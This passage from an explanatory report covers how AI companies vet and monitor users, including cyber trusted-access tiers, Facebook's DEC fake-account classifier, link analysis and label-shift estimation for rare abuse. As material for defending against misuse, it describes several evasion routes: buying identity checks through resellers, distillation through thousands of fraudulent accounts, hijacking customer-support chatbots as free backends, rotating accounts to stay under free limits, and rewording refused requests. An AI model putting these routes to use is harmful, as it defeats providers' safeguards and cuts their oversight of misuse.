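AI companies now use outside evidence about people and organisations to decide who may use some of their models' abilities. The practice is most developed in cybersecurity, where the same request can be honest or criminal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which could help someone fix the code or attack it. OpenAI first verified organisations that used its programming interface, but not their individual users, as IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reported. Trusted Access for Cyber extended identity checks to individuals in February 2026.

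OpenAI applies its classifiers less strictly to approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for working attack code for a published vulnerability. The ordinary service blocked or declined the request. A vetted user received the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI limited to a smaller group, would prepare an attack on a live server.

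The programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak security products and has two levels of access. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red is for organisations and includes the specialised models. OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor concerns the benefit of granting access and doesn't predict misuse. Daybreak Blue has less effect on some newer models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red.

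Anthropic runs a similar scheme with three tiers and gives more detail about the evidence it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a firm that tests clients' security can qualify for the middle tier, Red Team Access, with any one of several proofs, including recent credit for reporting a catalogued vulnerability, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

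Much of this resembles the transfer of trust to Pinterest. The source here is a public registry or certifying body, and a year-old registration works like the age of a Twitter account. Credit for finding a vulnerability is a stronger signal because it takes skill to earn, but it is mainly evidence of competence, and a competent attacker could earn it too.

Both companies also check who the applicant is. Anthropic's users may have to show a physical government ID and take a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude* page. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Venkatadri and colleagues wrote in 2016 that online services rarely used such checks because of the privacy concerns and the effort involved. An ID check can make it harder for a banned user to return with a new account, but it doesn't show how a new user will behave.

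Vetting could justify relaxed blocking by lowering the base rate of malicious requests. Take a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If one request in 100 is malicious, 14% of its flags are correct. If vetting reduces that to one in 1,000, fewer than 2% are correct, and nearly every block would stop honest work. The false-positive rate would probably rise as well, because professional testers' honest requests look like attacks, so approved users would differ from the public by more than label shift.

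Neither company's programme pages report whether vetting lowers the rate of misuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much approval changes what the models will do. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations. These figures measure how many people have access and what it lets them do. Calibrating the vetting would require the rate of confirmed misuse among approved users, broken down by the evidence they had presented, and ideally a comparison with rejected applicants.

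The companies could probably calculate some of this themselves. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access from those who break its policies. These withdrawals would serve as labels, although careful vetting may leave too few to learn much from. Rejected applicants are harder to compare because they never get the same access.

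Applicants can see little of how the decisions work. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. But it tells people who fail verification that its support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

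Some honest people can't qualify. OpenAI doesn't offer individual access to anyone under 18 or in certain regions, and individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs. An independent researcher can get only the lowest tier from either company, while an employee of a large firm may get more access through the firm's record. Pinterest users without a Facebook account would have faced the same disadvantage.

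People can also buy their way past identity checks. Resellers of access to Claude have recruited people in lower-income countries to complete the ID and selfie checks in person, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. The claim comes from a ChinaTalk investigation that relies largely on interviews, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes. If it is true, the check can confirm a real person's identity without showing who will use the account.

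## Fake accounts: from Facebook's social graph to AI services

To catch fake and hijacked accounts that got past its first checks, Facebook judged each account by the people, groups and devices connected to it, whereas an identity check examines one applicant at a time. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, DEC, after more than two years of use. By then it had found hundreds of millions of abusive accounts.

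### Twenty thousand features from the neighbours

The owner of an account decides how many friend requests it sends, but has little control over how many its friends send. Xu and colleagues call the account's own count a direct feature and the average count among its friends a deep feature. TraNet applied the same idea to 30 numbers per user, while DEC calculates more than 20,000.

Facebook's engineers specified paths through the site's graph, such as from a user to their groups and on to the photos in those groups, instead of writing these features one by one. DEC then summarises every property it finds at the end of each path. For a number such as age, the summaries include the mean, the maximum and the 25th percentile. For a category such as country, they include how many different values occur and how common the most frequent one is. Devices and network addresses are part of the graph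 too, so DEC can detect a batch of accounts that a script registered from one address. The paths go two steps out on average, and DEC samples at most 50 neighbours for each feature to limit the computation.

DEC uses no direct features. In an earlier experiment, a spam model relied so heavily on one direct feature, whether a user had posted a link, that it flagged almost everyone who had.

### Cheap labels first, good labels second

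The first stage of training uses approximate labels, which no person has checked. More than half of the labels for abusive accounts came from existing rules, such as a rule against sending friend requests too quickly. The rest came from user reports and from waves of attacks with a recognisable signature. Facebook had 30 million approximate labels for fake accounts and between 600,000 and 800,000 each for compromised, spamming and scamming accounts. It used 260 million random active accounts with no such label as benign examples.

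A neural network learns to detect all four kinds of abuse at once, so what it learns about fake accounts helps it detect the rarer kinds. After training, Facebook discards the network's own classifications and keeps the output of its last hidden layer, which summarizes each account in 32 numbers.

In the second stage, a small model of seven decision trees learns from these summaries and from 240,000 labels by human reviewers, half of which mark an account as abusive. Xu and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones on accounts that had passed Facebook's early checks.

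| Model | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct behaviour only, human labels | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Deep features, approximate labels only | 0.89 | 22% |
| Deep features, both stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The second stage more than doubled recall while barely changing the AUC, which averages over many cut-offs that Facebook would never use.

The errors in the approximate labels probably explain much of this gain. Reviewers found that 90% to 95% of the abusive labels were correct, so about 2 to 3 million were wrong. The benign labels probably contained more errors. Facebook estimated that 3.8% of its active accounts were abusive and undetected, and at that rate the 260 million "benign" accounts would include about 10 million abusive ones. DEC is meant to find these accounts, but the first stage trains the network to classify them as benign.

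Half the accounts in the test set were abusive, so the precision measured on it doesn't carry over to the live site. A recall of 50% at 95% precision on that set implies a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. On a site where 5% of accounts are abusive, the same cut-off would give a precision of only about 50%. But live precision never fell below 97% in the month Xu and colleagues report, so Facebook must have used a stricter cut-off and accepted a lower recall.

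Reviewers labelled 20,000 random accounts a day, and on average 3.8% were abusive. Adding back the accounts DEC had removed raises this to 5.2%, so DEC removed about 27% of the abuse that other systems would have left. That estimate may be too high, because attackers probably opened some accounts only to replace those DEC had taken down. DEC's recall was much higher on a random sample of all accounts, including those other systems had caught, at 98% with 95% precision.

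### Transfer within one platform

Here the source and target data come from the same website. The source accounts have approximate labels assigned by rules, while the target is a smaller set labelled by human reviewers. The accounts come from much the same population, so the main difference is how they were labelled. Most of the learning uses the approximate labels, and the reviewed labels are needed only to fit seven small trees.

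This approach suits a new product because the company can write rules on the first day. The company with the three-week-old assistant could flag any card that pays for ten new accounts within an hour, use those accounts as approximately labeled examples, and save its reviewers' time for the second stage. It would also need to keep the rules' inputs out of the model, because a network that receives the number of accounts per card can simply relearn the rule. DEC largely avoids this problem because a rule about an account's own friend requests uses a direct feature, so the network has to learn what the surroundings of the flagged accounts have in common.

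But the second stage still requires many reviews. At a prevalence of 3.8%, Facebook's 20,000 daily reviews yield about 760 abusive accounts, so collecting 120,000 that way would take more than five months. A start-up that reviews 100 random accounts a day would find about four.

### Levy and Robinson's objection

Some commentators have suggested that platforms that can't read encrypted messages could find child abusers from metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often. Levy and Robinson (2022) examined this idea in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, using DEC as their example. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was a technical director at the intelligence agency GCHQ. They concluded that a system like DEC would fail for nearly every kind of child abuse, with the possible exception of images that people share widely in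 disgust or as a joke.

Their argument starts with the approximate labels. Rules catch spammers fairly well because spammers behave alike and their targets complain. Child abusers are much rarer, probably by orders of magnitude, and they change their methods. Many children don't report abuse because they are ashamed or afraid, or don't yet recognise it. Reviewers can't correct the labels either, because they often can't tell grooming from an ordinary friendship without reading the messages.

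A rule's labels become less accurate as abuse becomes rarer. Suppose a rule flags half of all abusive accounts and one innocent account in 1,000. If 5% of a million accounts are abusive, the rule flags 25,000 abusive accounts and 950 innocent ones, so 96% of its labels are right, which is close to Facebook's experience. If only one account in 10,000 is abusive, it flags 50 abusive accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 5% of its labels are right. The first stage would then mostly learn what the wrongly flagged accounts have in common.

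Levy and Robinson also argue that grooming does a different kind of harm from spam. A spammer has to reach many people, which leaves traces in the graph before most of the damage is done. A groomer needs only a few contacts and works hard to seem normal to them, so any detectable change may come after the harm. Xu and colleagues admit that DEC is weaker on accounts with few connections but say that such accounts do less damage, which is clearly untrue of child abuse. Facebook can suspend an account under its own rules, but police need evidence, and a tip from metadata would amount to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy".

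The case against approximate labels is convincing. The performance comparison is less fair, because Levy and Robinson cite DEC's 50% recall on the hardest accounts and not its 98% on all accounts. They contrast it with PhotoDNA, an image-matching tool whose false-positive rate they put at about one in 50 billion. But PhotoDNA only recognises known images, so it can't detect a grooming conversation. Citing the 98% wouldn't make the proposal convincing, though, because much of that recall comes from accounts that other systems already catch, and those systems rarely catch groomers.

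They object mainly to using metadata alone. They accept that it could show where to look more closely, and they suggest a language model on a child's phone that warns of grooming. AI companies can usually read at least some of the conversations behind a flag, so missing evidence is less of an obstacle for them. Rarity remains a problem. A person who uses one account to ask for help with a weapon is more like the groomer than the spammer, and a system like DEC would probably miss both that person and the groomer.

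### Signals that remain on an AI service

Most of DEC's graph would be empty on an AI assistant, but some of it would survive.

| Signal | Facebook | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, groups and messages between users | A main source of DEC's features | Mostly missing |
| Complaints from victims | Recipients of spam can report it | Someone who receives a phishing email rarely knows which assistant wrote it |
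| Payment | Few ordinary users pay | Can link accounts that use the same card |
| Device and network address | Can link accounts | Can link accounts, but many business requests come through shared servers |
| Timing | Bursts of posts or friend requests | Bursts of requests, or accounts that work in step |
| Text | Mostly addressed to other people | Instructions to the model, which may reveal the purpose |

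The loss of complaints matters for training as well as detection, because user reports were one of Facebook's sources of approximate labels.

Accounts with no friend connections can still share a card or a phone. Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends searching for such shared attributes, a method it calls link analysis, when each account looks clean on its own. Families and offices also share devices and addresses, so a link justifies a closer look but doesn't prove abuse.

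Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how several signals together can reveal fake accounts. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train their own models. The accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each, which a busy honest user could also reach. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and request metadata.

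The prompts often looked harmless. One typical example told the model to act as an expert data analyst. It looked suspicious only when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic doesn't give a recall or false-positive rate for its detectors. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could give a new service some known warning signs before it has its own labels.

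Other signals can be found in a single user's activity. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for repeated, slightly altered versions of a refused request, and for sessions that switch suddenly from ordinary questions to running code or seeking sensitive data. Both patterns can have innocent explanations. Someone may reword a refused question because the model misunderstood it, and programmers often ask a question before running code.

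### Freeloading and resale

Some abuse of AI services has no close counterpart on social media. Running a large model is expensive, so free access to one is worth taking and reselling. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) study projects that take free access meant for a company's own website or app and offer it to other programs, against the company's terms. One project they cite turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a backend for coding tools.

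Hou and colleagues found 513 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, drawing on 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. This doesn't show how common freeloading is, because they studied code, not traffic. Most of the projects were obscure, with a median of one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and ten projects had 89% of all the stars.

A classifier that reads single messages is little help here, because the requests may be ordinary coding or homework questions. Whether they break the rules depends on who is using the access and how much they use. About 19% of the routes that Hou and colleagues traced from a project to an AI service included software for choosing among several accounts. With this software, each account can stay within its free allowance while the accounts together exceed what one person may use.

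Resale also puts many people behind one account. Anthropic found a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude's abilities with those of unrelated customers. Such an account's history doesn't describe any one person. If one customer writes phishing emails, everyone else's requests will make them harder to detect in an account-level average, and banning the account will also cut off customers who did nothing wrong.

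The rules differ between services too. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 prohibited at least one practice involved in freeloading, but only 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. Holding five free accounts may therefore break one service's rules but not another's, which is definition shift. For detection, Hou and colleagues advise companies to check, each time the model runs, that the user qualifies for free access, and to monitor coordinated use of free allowances across accounts.

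Stripe's figures give a rough idea of the base rate. Hou and colleagues cite its finding of suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports a later figure of one in six, but that covers attempted sign-ups by any "bad actor", so the two figures don't show a rise. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials from November 2025 to February 2026, with much of the increase coming from AI companies. More trials or better detection could explain part of that increase, and Stripe has a commercial interest in the figures because it sells fraud detection. Still, if this abuse is anywhere near as common as the figures suggest, Facebook's approximate labels are a much better model for catching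 freeloaders than for catching rare, dangerous users.

### Finding groups without labels

A new service can also look for groups of accounts before it has any labels. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes a method for this developed at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. The method is based on what fraud costs. Fraudsters can open another thousand accounts cheaply, but they have to take the money out through drivers or merchants, who are harder to recruit and often have to pass identity checks. To work cheaply and at scale, fraudsters therefore have to move money from many accounts through the same few drivers or merchants.

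The method begins with a weak signal, which is something common among fraudsters but also found among honest users, such as paying with a promotional code. For each driver or merchant it takes three steps:

1. Count all transactions, t, and those with the signal, s.
2. Pull the share with the signal towards the platform-wide share, p, using the average number of transactions per driver, M: p̃ = (s + M·p) / (t + M).
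3. Score how far the result lies above the platform-wide share: z = (p̃ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / t).

Suppose 5% of all trips use a code and the average driver makes 100 trips.

| Driver | Trips (t) | With a code (s) | Adjusted share (p̃) | Score (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and honest | 2 | 2 | 6.9% | 0.1 |
| Busy and honest | 400 | 28 | 6.6% | 1.5 |
| Colluding | 400 | 360 | 73% | 62 |

The second step prevents a coincidence on two trips from raising an alarm. He and Loh use the score only for ranking, not as a probability, because transactions by one gang aren't independent. They recommend a threshold of 40 because scores stayed below about 30 when no attack was under way. The method therefore needs no labelled accounts, but setting the threshold requires a period without attacks, which a three-week-old assistant may not have had.

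In a case of promotion abuse, the code alone had a precision of 16%. With a threshold of 10, the method reached 91% precision and found more than 99% of the known fraudsters. Raising the threshold to 40 increased precision to 94%, lowered recall to about 90%, and left reviewers only 59 drivers to examine. The known fraudsters were accounts that Grab had blocked after manual review, so the recall figures exclude undetected fraudsters.

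In the second case, which involved stolen credit cards, incomplete labels made the method look less precise than it probably was. The weak signal was a device that looked faked or tampered with, and the method flagged 466 users. Only 81 of them were on the police list, a precision of 17%. About 15 months later, He and Loh checked 20 of the other 385 and found that all had lost access, with notes that pointed to payment fraud. From this they estimate a true precision of at least 87%, although 20 accounts is a small sample. The method also missed the 44% of known fraudsters whose devices didn't show the signal.

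The formula contributed less than the convergence itself. In both cases, counting transactions with the signal picked out the same drivers or merchants as the formula at the threshold of 40. The formula helped more in a test with artificial attacks on public data, where its precision for users was 92%, compared with 57% for counting.

He and Loh haven't tested the method on other platforms. On an AI assistant, accounts might share a payment card, a device or a network address, though free accounts may not have a card. But the economic argument is weaker there, because users can take the model's answers out of the service without going through a verified merchant.

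Honest users can also behave alike. Suppose 5% of an assistant's accounts reach their daily free limit, and the average network address has 100 accounts. If 240 of 300 students on a university network reach the limit before a deadline, the network scores about 45, which is above Grab's threshold. Grab sends its alerts to human reviewers before blocking anyone, and an AI company would need to do the same.

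The company could use the groups that reviewers confirm as approximate labels for a first stage like Facebook's, but those labels would train the network on organised abuse. If the two romance scammers among the assistant's nine confirmed accounts work alone, each with their own card and phone, the company will have to find similar scammers from what they write.

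## Correcting for a different rate of abuse: a worked example

The messaging platform may already have a classifier that reads whole conversations and recognises romance scams and other abuse. Suppose the company moves it to the assistant unchanged, and it flags 80% of abusive sessions and 2% of benign ones on both services. On the messaging platform 5% of sessions are abusive, but on the assistant only 0.1% are. These invented numbers describe pure label shift.

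| Per 100,000 sessions | Messaging platform | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 5,000 | 100 |
| Abusive and flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| Benign and flagged | 1,900 | 1,998 |
| All flagged | 5,900 | 2,078 |
| Precision | 68% | 4% |

Two in three flags were correct on the messaging platform, but on the assistant, reviewers would read about 26 flagged sessions for each abusive one they found. The AUC is the same on both services (about 0.98, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width).

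### Correcting the scores

The classifier's scores are too high on the assistant because they still reflect a base rate of 5%. If they are calibrated for the messaging platform, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 there. Label shift multiplies the odds by the same factor for every session. With p for the source's base rate and q for the target's:

odds on the target = odds on the source × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

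Here the factor is (0.001 / 0.999) / (0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.019. Odds of 9 become 0.17, which is a probability of 0.17 / 1.17, or about 0.15.

| Score on the messaging platform | Corrected score on the assistant |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem and doesn't require retraining the classifier. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested it on neural networks trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, correcting the scores with the true rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

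The correction keeps the sessions in the same order, so it can't help the classifier find more abuse, only show how far to trust each score. A company that suspends users at a true probability of 0.9 would have to raise its cut-off on the uncorrected scores from 0.9 to about 0.998. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would reduce the rule's recall from 37% to under 5%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, saw a similar effect in image classifiers. Under the most extreme shift they tried, correcting the scores slightly raised accuracy but clearly lowered the average recall across classes, because the corrected classifier missed more examples of the rare classes.

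### Estimating the new base rate from the flags

The company doesn't know that q is 0.1%, but it can count flags. Some flags come from abusive sessions and the rest from benign ones:

flag rate = recall × q + false-positive rate × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives:

q = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The assistant's flag rate is 2.078%, so q = (0.02078 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.001, or 0.1%. The recall and false-positive rate come from labelled source data, and the flag rate comes from unlabelled target data.

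Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations, which they solve by inverting the confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true classes). After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a version for screening tests in 1966. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) point out in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* that the method is also the same as "adjusted classify and count" and the confusion-matrix method that Saerens and colleagues used for comparison.

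The method rests on three assumptions:

- The change is pure label shift. For two classes it is enough that the recall and false-positive rate carry over.
- Every class on the target also occurs on the source, so the source data must include some abuse.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. For two classes, this means that the recall and false-positive rate differ. If the classifier flagged abusive and benign sessions equally often, the formula would divide by zero.

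The scores don't have to be calibrated, and the classifier doesn't even have to be good. However, a weak classifier needs far more data.

### How many sessions it takes

Three weeks after launch, the assistant might have 10,000 sessions. On average 208 of them would get a flag, 200 of them benign and 8 abusive. But the total varies by about 14 from sample to sample by chance alone, which is more than the 8 flags the company is trying to detect. For n sessions, the standard error of the estimate is:

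standard error of q = √[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n] / (recall − false-positive rate)

With 10,000 sessions, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, nearly twice the 0.1% base rate that the company wants to estimate. In more than a quarter of such samples, the classifier would flag fewer than 200 sessions and the estimated base rate would be negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. That avoids an impossible base rate, but using zero in the score correction would turn every score into zero.

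The same sessions do show that abuse is much rarer than on the messaging platform, because a base rate of 5% would have produced about 590 flags. Lipton and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test for label shift. If the assistant had exactly 208 flags, a 95% interval for its base rate would run from zero to about 0.46%, so a session with a source score of 0.9 could have a probability of abuse anywhere from 0 to 0.44. The company would know that it shouldn't suspend people automatically at 0.9, but it couldn't say how many of the flagged sessions were abusive.

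Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would require roughly 840,000 sessions. At 10,000 sessions every three weeks, collecting them would take almost five years, and the base rate could easily change in that time. Lipton and colleagues point out that when data arrive continuously, a longer window gives a more precise but less up-to-date estimate.

The false-positive rate is also an estimate. If the company measured it on 10,000 benign sessions from the messaging platform, its standard error would be 0.14 points, and the standard error of q would rise from 0.18 to 0.26 points. An error in the recall would hardly matter when abuse is this rare. If the false-positive rate is different on the assistant, more sessions won't correct the estimate.

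If the scores follow bell curves, a stricter cut-off could give the same classifier a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 42%. It would miss more abuse but raise far fewer false flags, so about 200,000 sessions would be enough to estimate the abuse rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest smallest singular value, a measure of how far the matrix is from being impossible to invert. Here, following that rule would mean choosing the looser cut-off, so it is a poor guide when the target class is very rare.

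### Expectation maximisation

Counting flags throws away information, because a session scored 0.999 counts the same as one just above the cut-off. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. It is an instance of expectation maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing. Here the missing data are the target's labels. The steps are:

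1. Start with the source's base rate as the guess for q.
2. Correct every target score using the current guess.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the classifier gives only two scores, 0.68 to flagged sessions and 0.011 to all others, and these match the true frequencies of abuse in the two groups on the messaging platform. With the assistant's flag rate of 2.078%, the estimated base rate falls from 5% to 2.4% after one round, 1.5% after two and 0.71% after five. It is still 0.22% after 20 rounds and takes about 80 to reach 0.11%. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds on their artificial data, but every class there made up at least 10% of the cases. Stopping after five rounds here would overestimate the base rate sevenfold.

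Extra rounds take little computation. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, also proved that the quantity EM maximises is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a peak that is only local, and standard optimisation software can replace the rounds.

Calibration is a bigger problem because EM treats every score as a true probability. If the classifier scored unflagged sessions 0.02 instead of 0.011, the final estimate would be 0.88% instead of 0.1%. The error is too small to notice in a single score, but it affects nearly 98% of the sessions. Modern neural networks often have larger calibration errors.

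Alexandari and colleagues recommend two remedies. The first is to recalibrate the scores on held-out source data with a method that can shift them up or down as well as make them more or less extreme. Temperature scaling, a popular method, can only change how extreme they are, and Alexandari and colleagues found that it left systematic bias. The second is to start from the classifier's average score on the source data instead of the share of abusive labels there. In the example with the wrong score of 0.02, the average is 5.9% instead of 5%, and using it brings the estimate back to 0.09%. With the first remedy in place, EM did better than black-box shift estimation and a later version of it, RLLS, on handwritten digits, photographs and eye scans.

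Saerens and colleagues had also found EM more accurate than the confusion-matrix method. When the true rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, EM's estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8% and the confusion-matrix method's from 21.5% to 31.3%. Errors of this size are tolerable when the true rate is 20%, but even the smallest is 15 times the assistant's base rate.

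### Newer estimators

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 improve on these two. Most of their tests use balanced or moderately unbalanced data, so the gains may not carry over to abuse that occurs once in 1,000 sessions.

Zhang and colleagues propose an incremental method, LEIP, which first counts the predicted classes of the most confident cases. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, corrects each one using the count so far, and adds the result to the count. On a ten-class photograph dataset with good calibration, 2,500 validation images and the most extreme shift, the mean squared error in thousandths was 2.07 for LEIP, 3.16 for EM and 4.66 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS was clearly best, at 5.27 compared with 12.62 for LEIP and 14.06 for EM. A company that doubts its calibration therefore has good reason to prefer the confusion-matrix approach, which RLLS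 uses.

LEIP would probably do badly on the assistant because it counts each case as entirely abusive or entirely benign. With the two-score classifier above, the most confident cases would all be unflagged sessions, which LEIP would count as benign. Its running count would then contain no abuse, so it would correct every flagged session to benign too and estimate a base rate of zero.

A Bayesian method starts with an assumption about which base rates are plausible and revises it as data arrive. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, use the data to set how strong that assumption should be. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the estimated class shares match the true ones. In their hardest long-tailed test on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, their method's error was 0.180, compared with 0.351 for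 black-box shift estimation and 1.584 for EM. The classifier was right on 52.8% of the images after correction by their method and 46.0% after correction by EM.

The online version of the method updates its estimate after every case, so it can track a changing base rate. It scored 0.224 on the same test. A setting controls the size of each update, and larger updates adapt faster but less accurately. It needed 1,500 to 2,000 cases to settle on a dataset with 100 classes, and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet. The assistant has about that many sessions, but only around ten of them are abusive.

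Another approach is to report an interval instead of a single number. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents a method for two classes called Precise Quantifier. The method sorts the labelled cases into bins by score, estimates what share of each class falls into each bin, and then works out which base rates could have produced the mix of scores on the target. Its interval includes the uncertainty from the labelled data, which a calculation based only on the target's flags leaves out. The intervals were narrower than those of earlier methods when the classifier was good and labelled cases were plentiful relative to target cases. The company is in roughly that position, with a large source and a small target. If the interval reached zero, the company would also know not to treat a lucky estimate as a fact.

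Moreo and colleagues replace the bins with smooth curves and compare scores by their ratios. Using ratios matters for rare abuse because scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same on an ordinary scale but correspond to 0.65 and 0.95 on the assistant. Their method was competitive with the best alternatives across 42 datasets and often better than earlier smooth-curve methods.

The small number of abusive sessions in the logs limits how precise any estimator can be. Even if the company knew the correct label for all 10,000 sessions, the number of abusive ones would vary by about three around an average of ten, giving a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. That is about a sixth of the 0.18 points from counting flags, so labeling sessions would improve the estimate much more than refining the formula would.

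### Measuring the base rate with labels

The simplest direct method is to label a random sample. A standard error of 0.02 percentage points requires about 25,000 labelled sessions, compared with 840,000 unlabelled ones. That is still a lot for a small company to read, and only about 25 of the sessions would be abusive.

Weighted sampling makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 sessions, and the company labels half of the flagged ones and one in 100 of the others, about 2,000 in all. It then counts each abusive session in the flagged sample as two and each one in the unflagged sample as 100. The estimate is still correct on average, and its standard error is 0.045 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for a random sample of the same size. Most of the remaining error comes from the 20 abusive sessions that the classifier missed. About four times in five, the sample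 would contain none of them, and the estimate would be about 0.08%. If it contained one, the estimate would be about 0.18%.

Pinterest uses this approach every day to measure the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had by then been running for more than a year. A post's chance of being sampled depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A language model labels each sampled post according to the written policy. The system then divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection and reports the estimated share with a 95% confidence interval.

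In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 over sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest could typically detect week-to-week relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. The language model cost about 95% less per label than human review.

Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose what to label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a base rate of about 0.5%. When they severely degraded the score, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate in relative terms, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. A company could therefore use a borrowed classifier for sampling before knowing how well it had transferred.

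Relying too heavily on the score also widens the interval. In the same simulation, multiplying views by the score made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. But using the score's fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few violating posts with low scores then carried very large weights.

The language model makes mistakes too, and at low base rates its false positives matter most. Dobi and colleagues give an example where the base rate is 0.1% and the labeller has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The measured rate would be 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, because about half of the positive labels would be wrong. The formula for estimating q from the flag rate can correct this, with the language model in place of the classifier. But the company would need a very accurate estimate of the model's false-positive rate, so people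 would have to check many thousands of benign cases. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure, and applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

Because the assistant has only 10,000 sessions, its owner could have a language model label all of them instead of sampling. A labeller as accurate as the one in that example would mark about 19 sessions as abusive, nine of them correctly. Staff could read all 19 in an afternoon and remove the false ones. They might have to read the other 9,981 to find the one abusive session the model missed.

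## When the correction fails

The estimate of the assistant's abuse rate relies on the classifier flagging 80% of abusive sessions and 2% of benign ones, as it does on the messaging platform. The company can't check those two rates on the assistant without labels. If either rate is different there, or if the assistant attracts a kind of abuse that the messaging platform never had, the estimate can be badly wrong.

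### Different benign users

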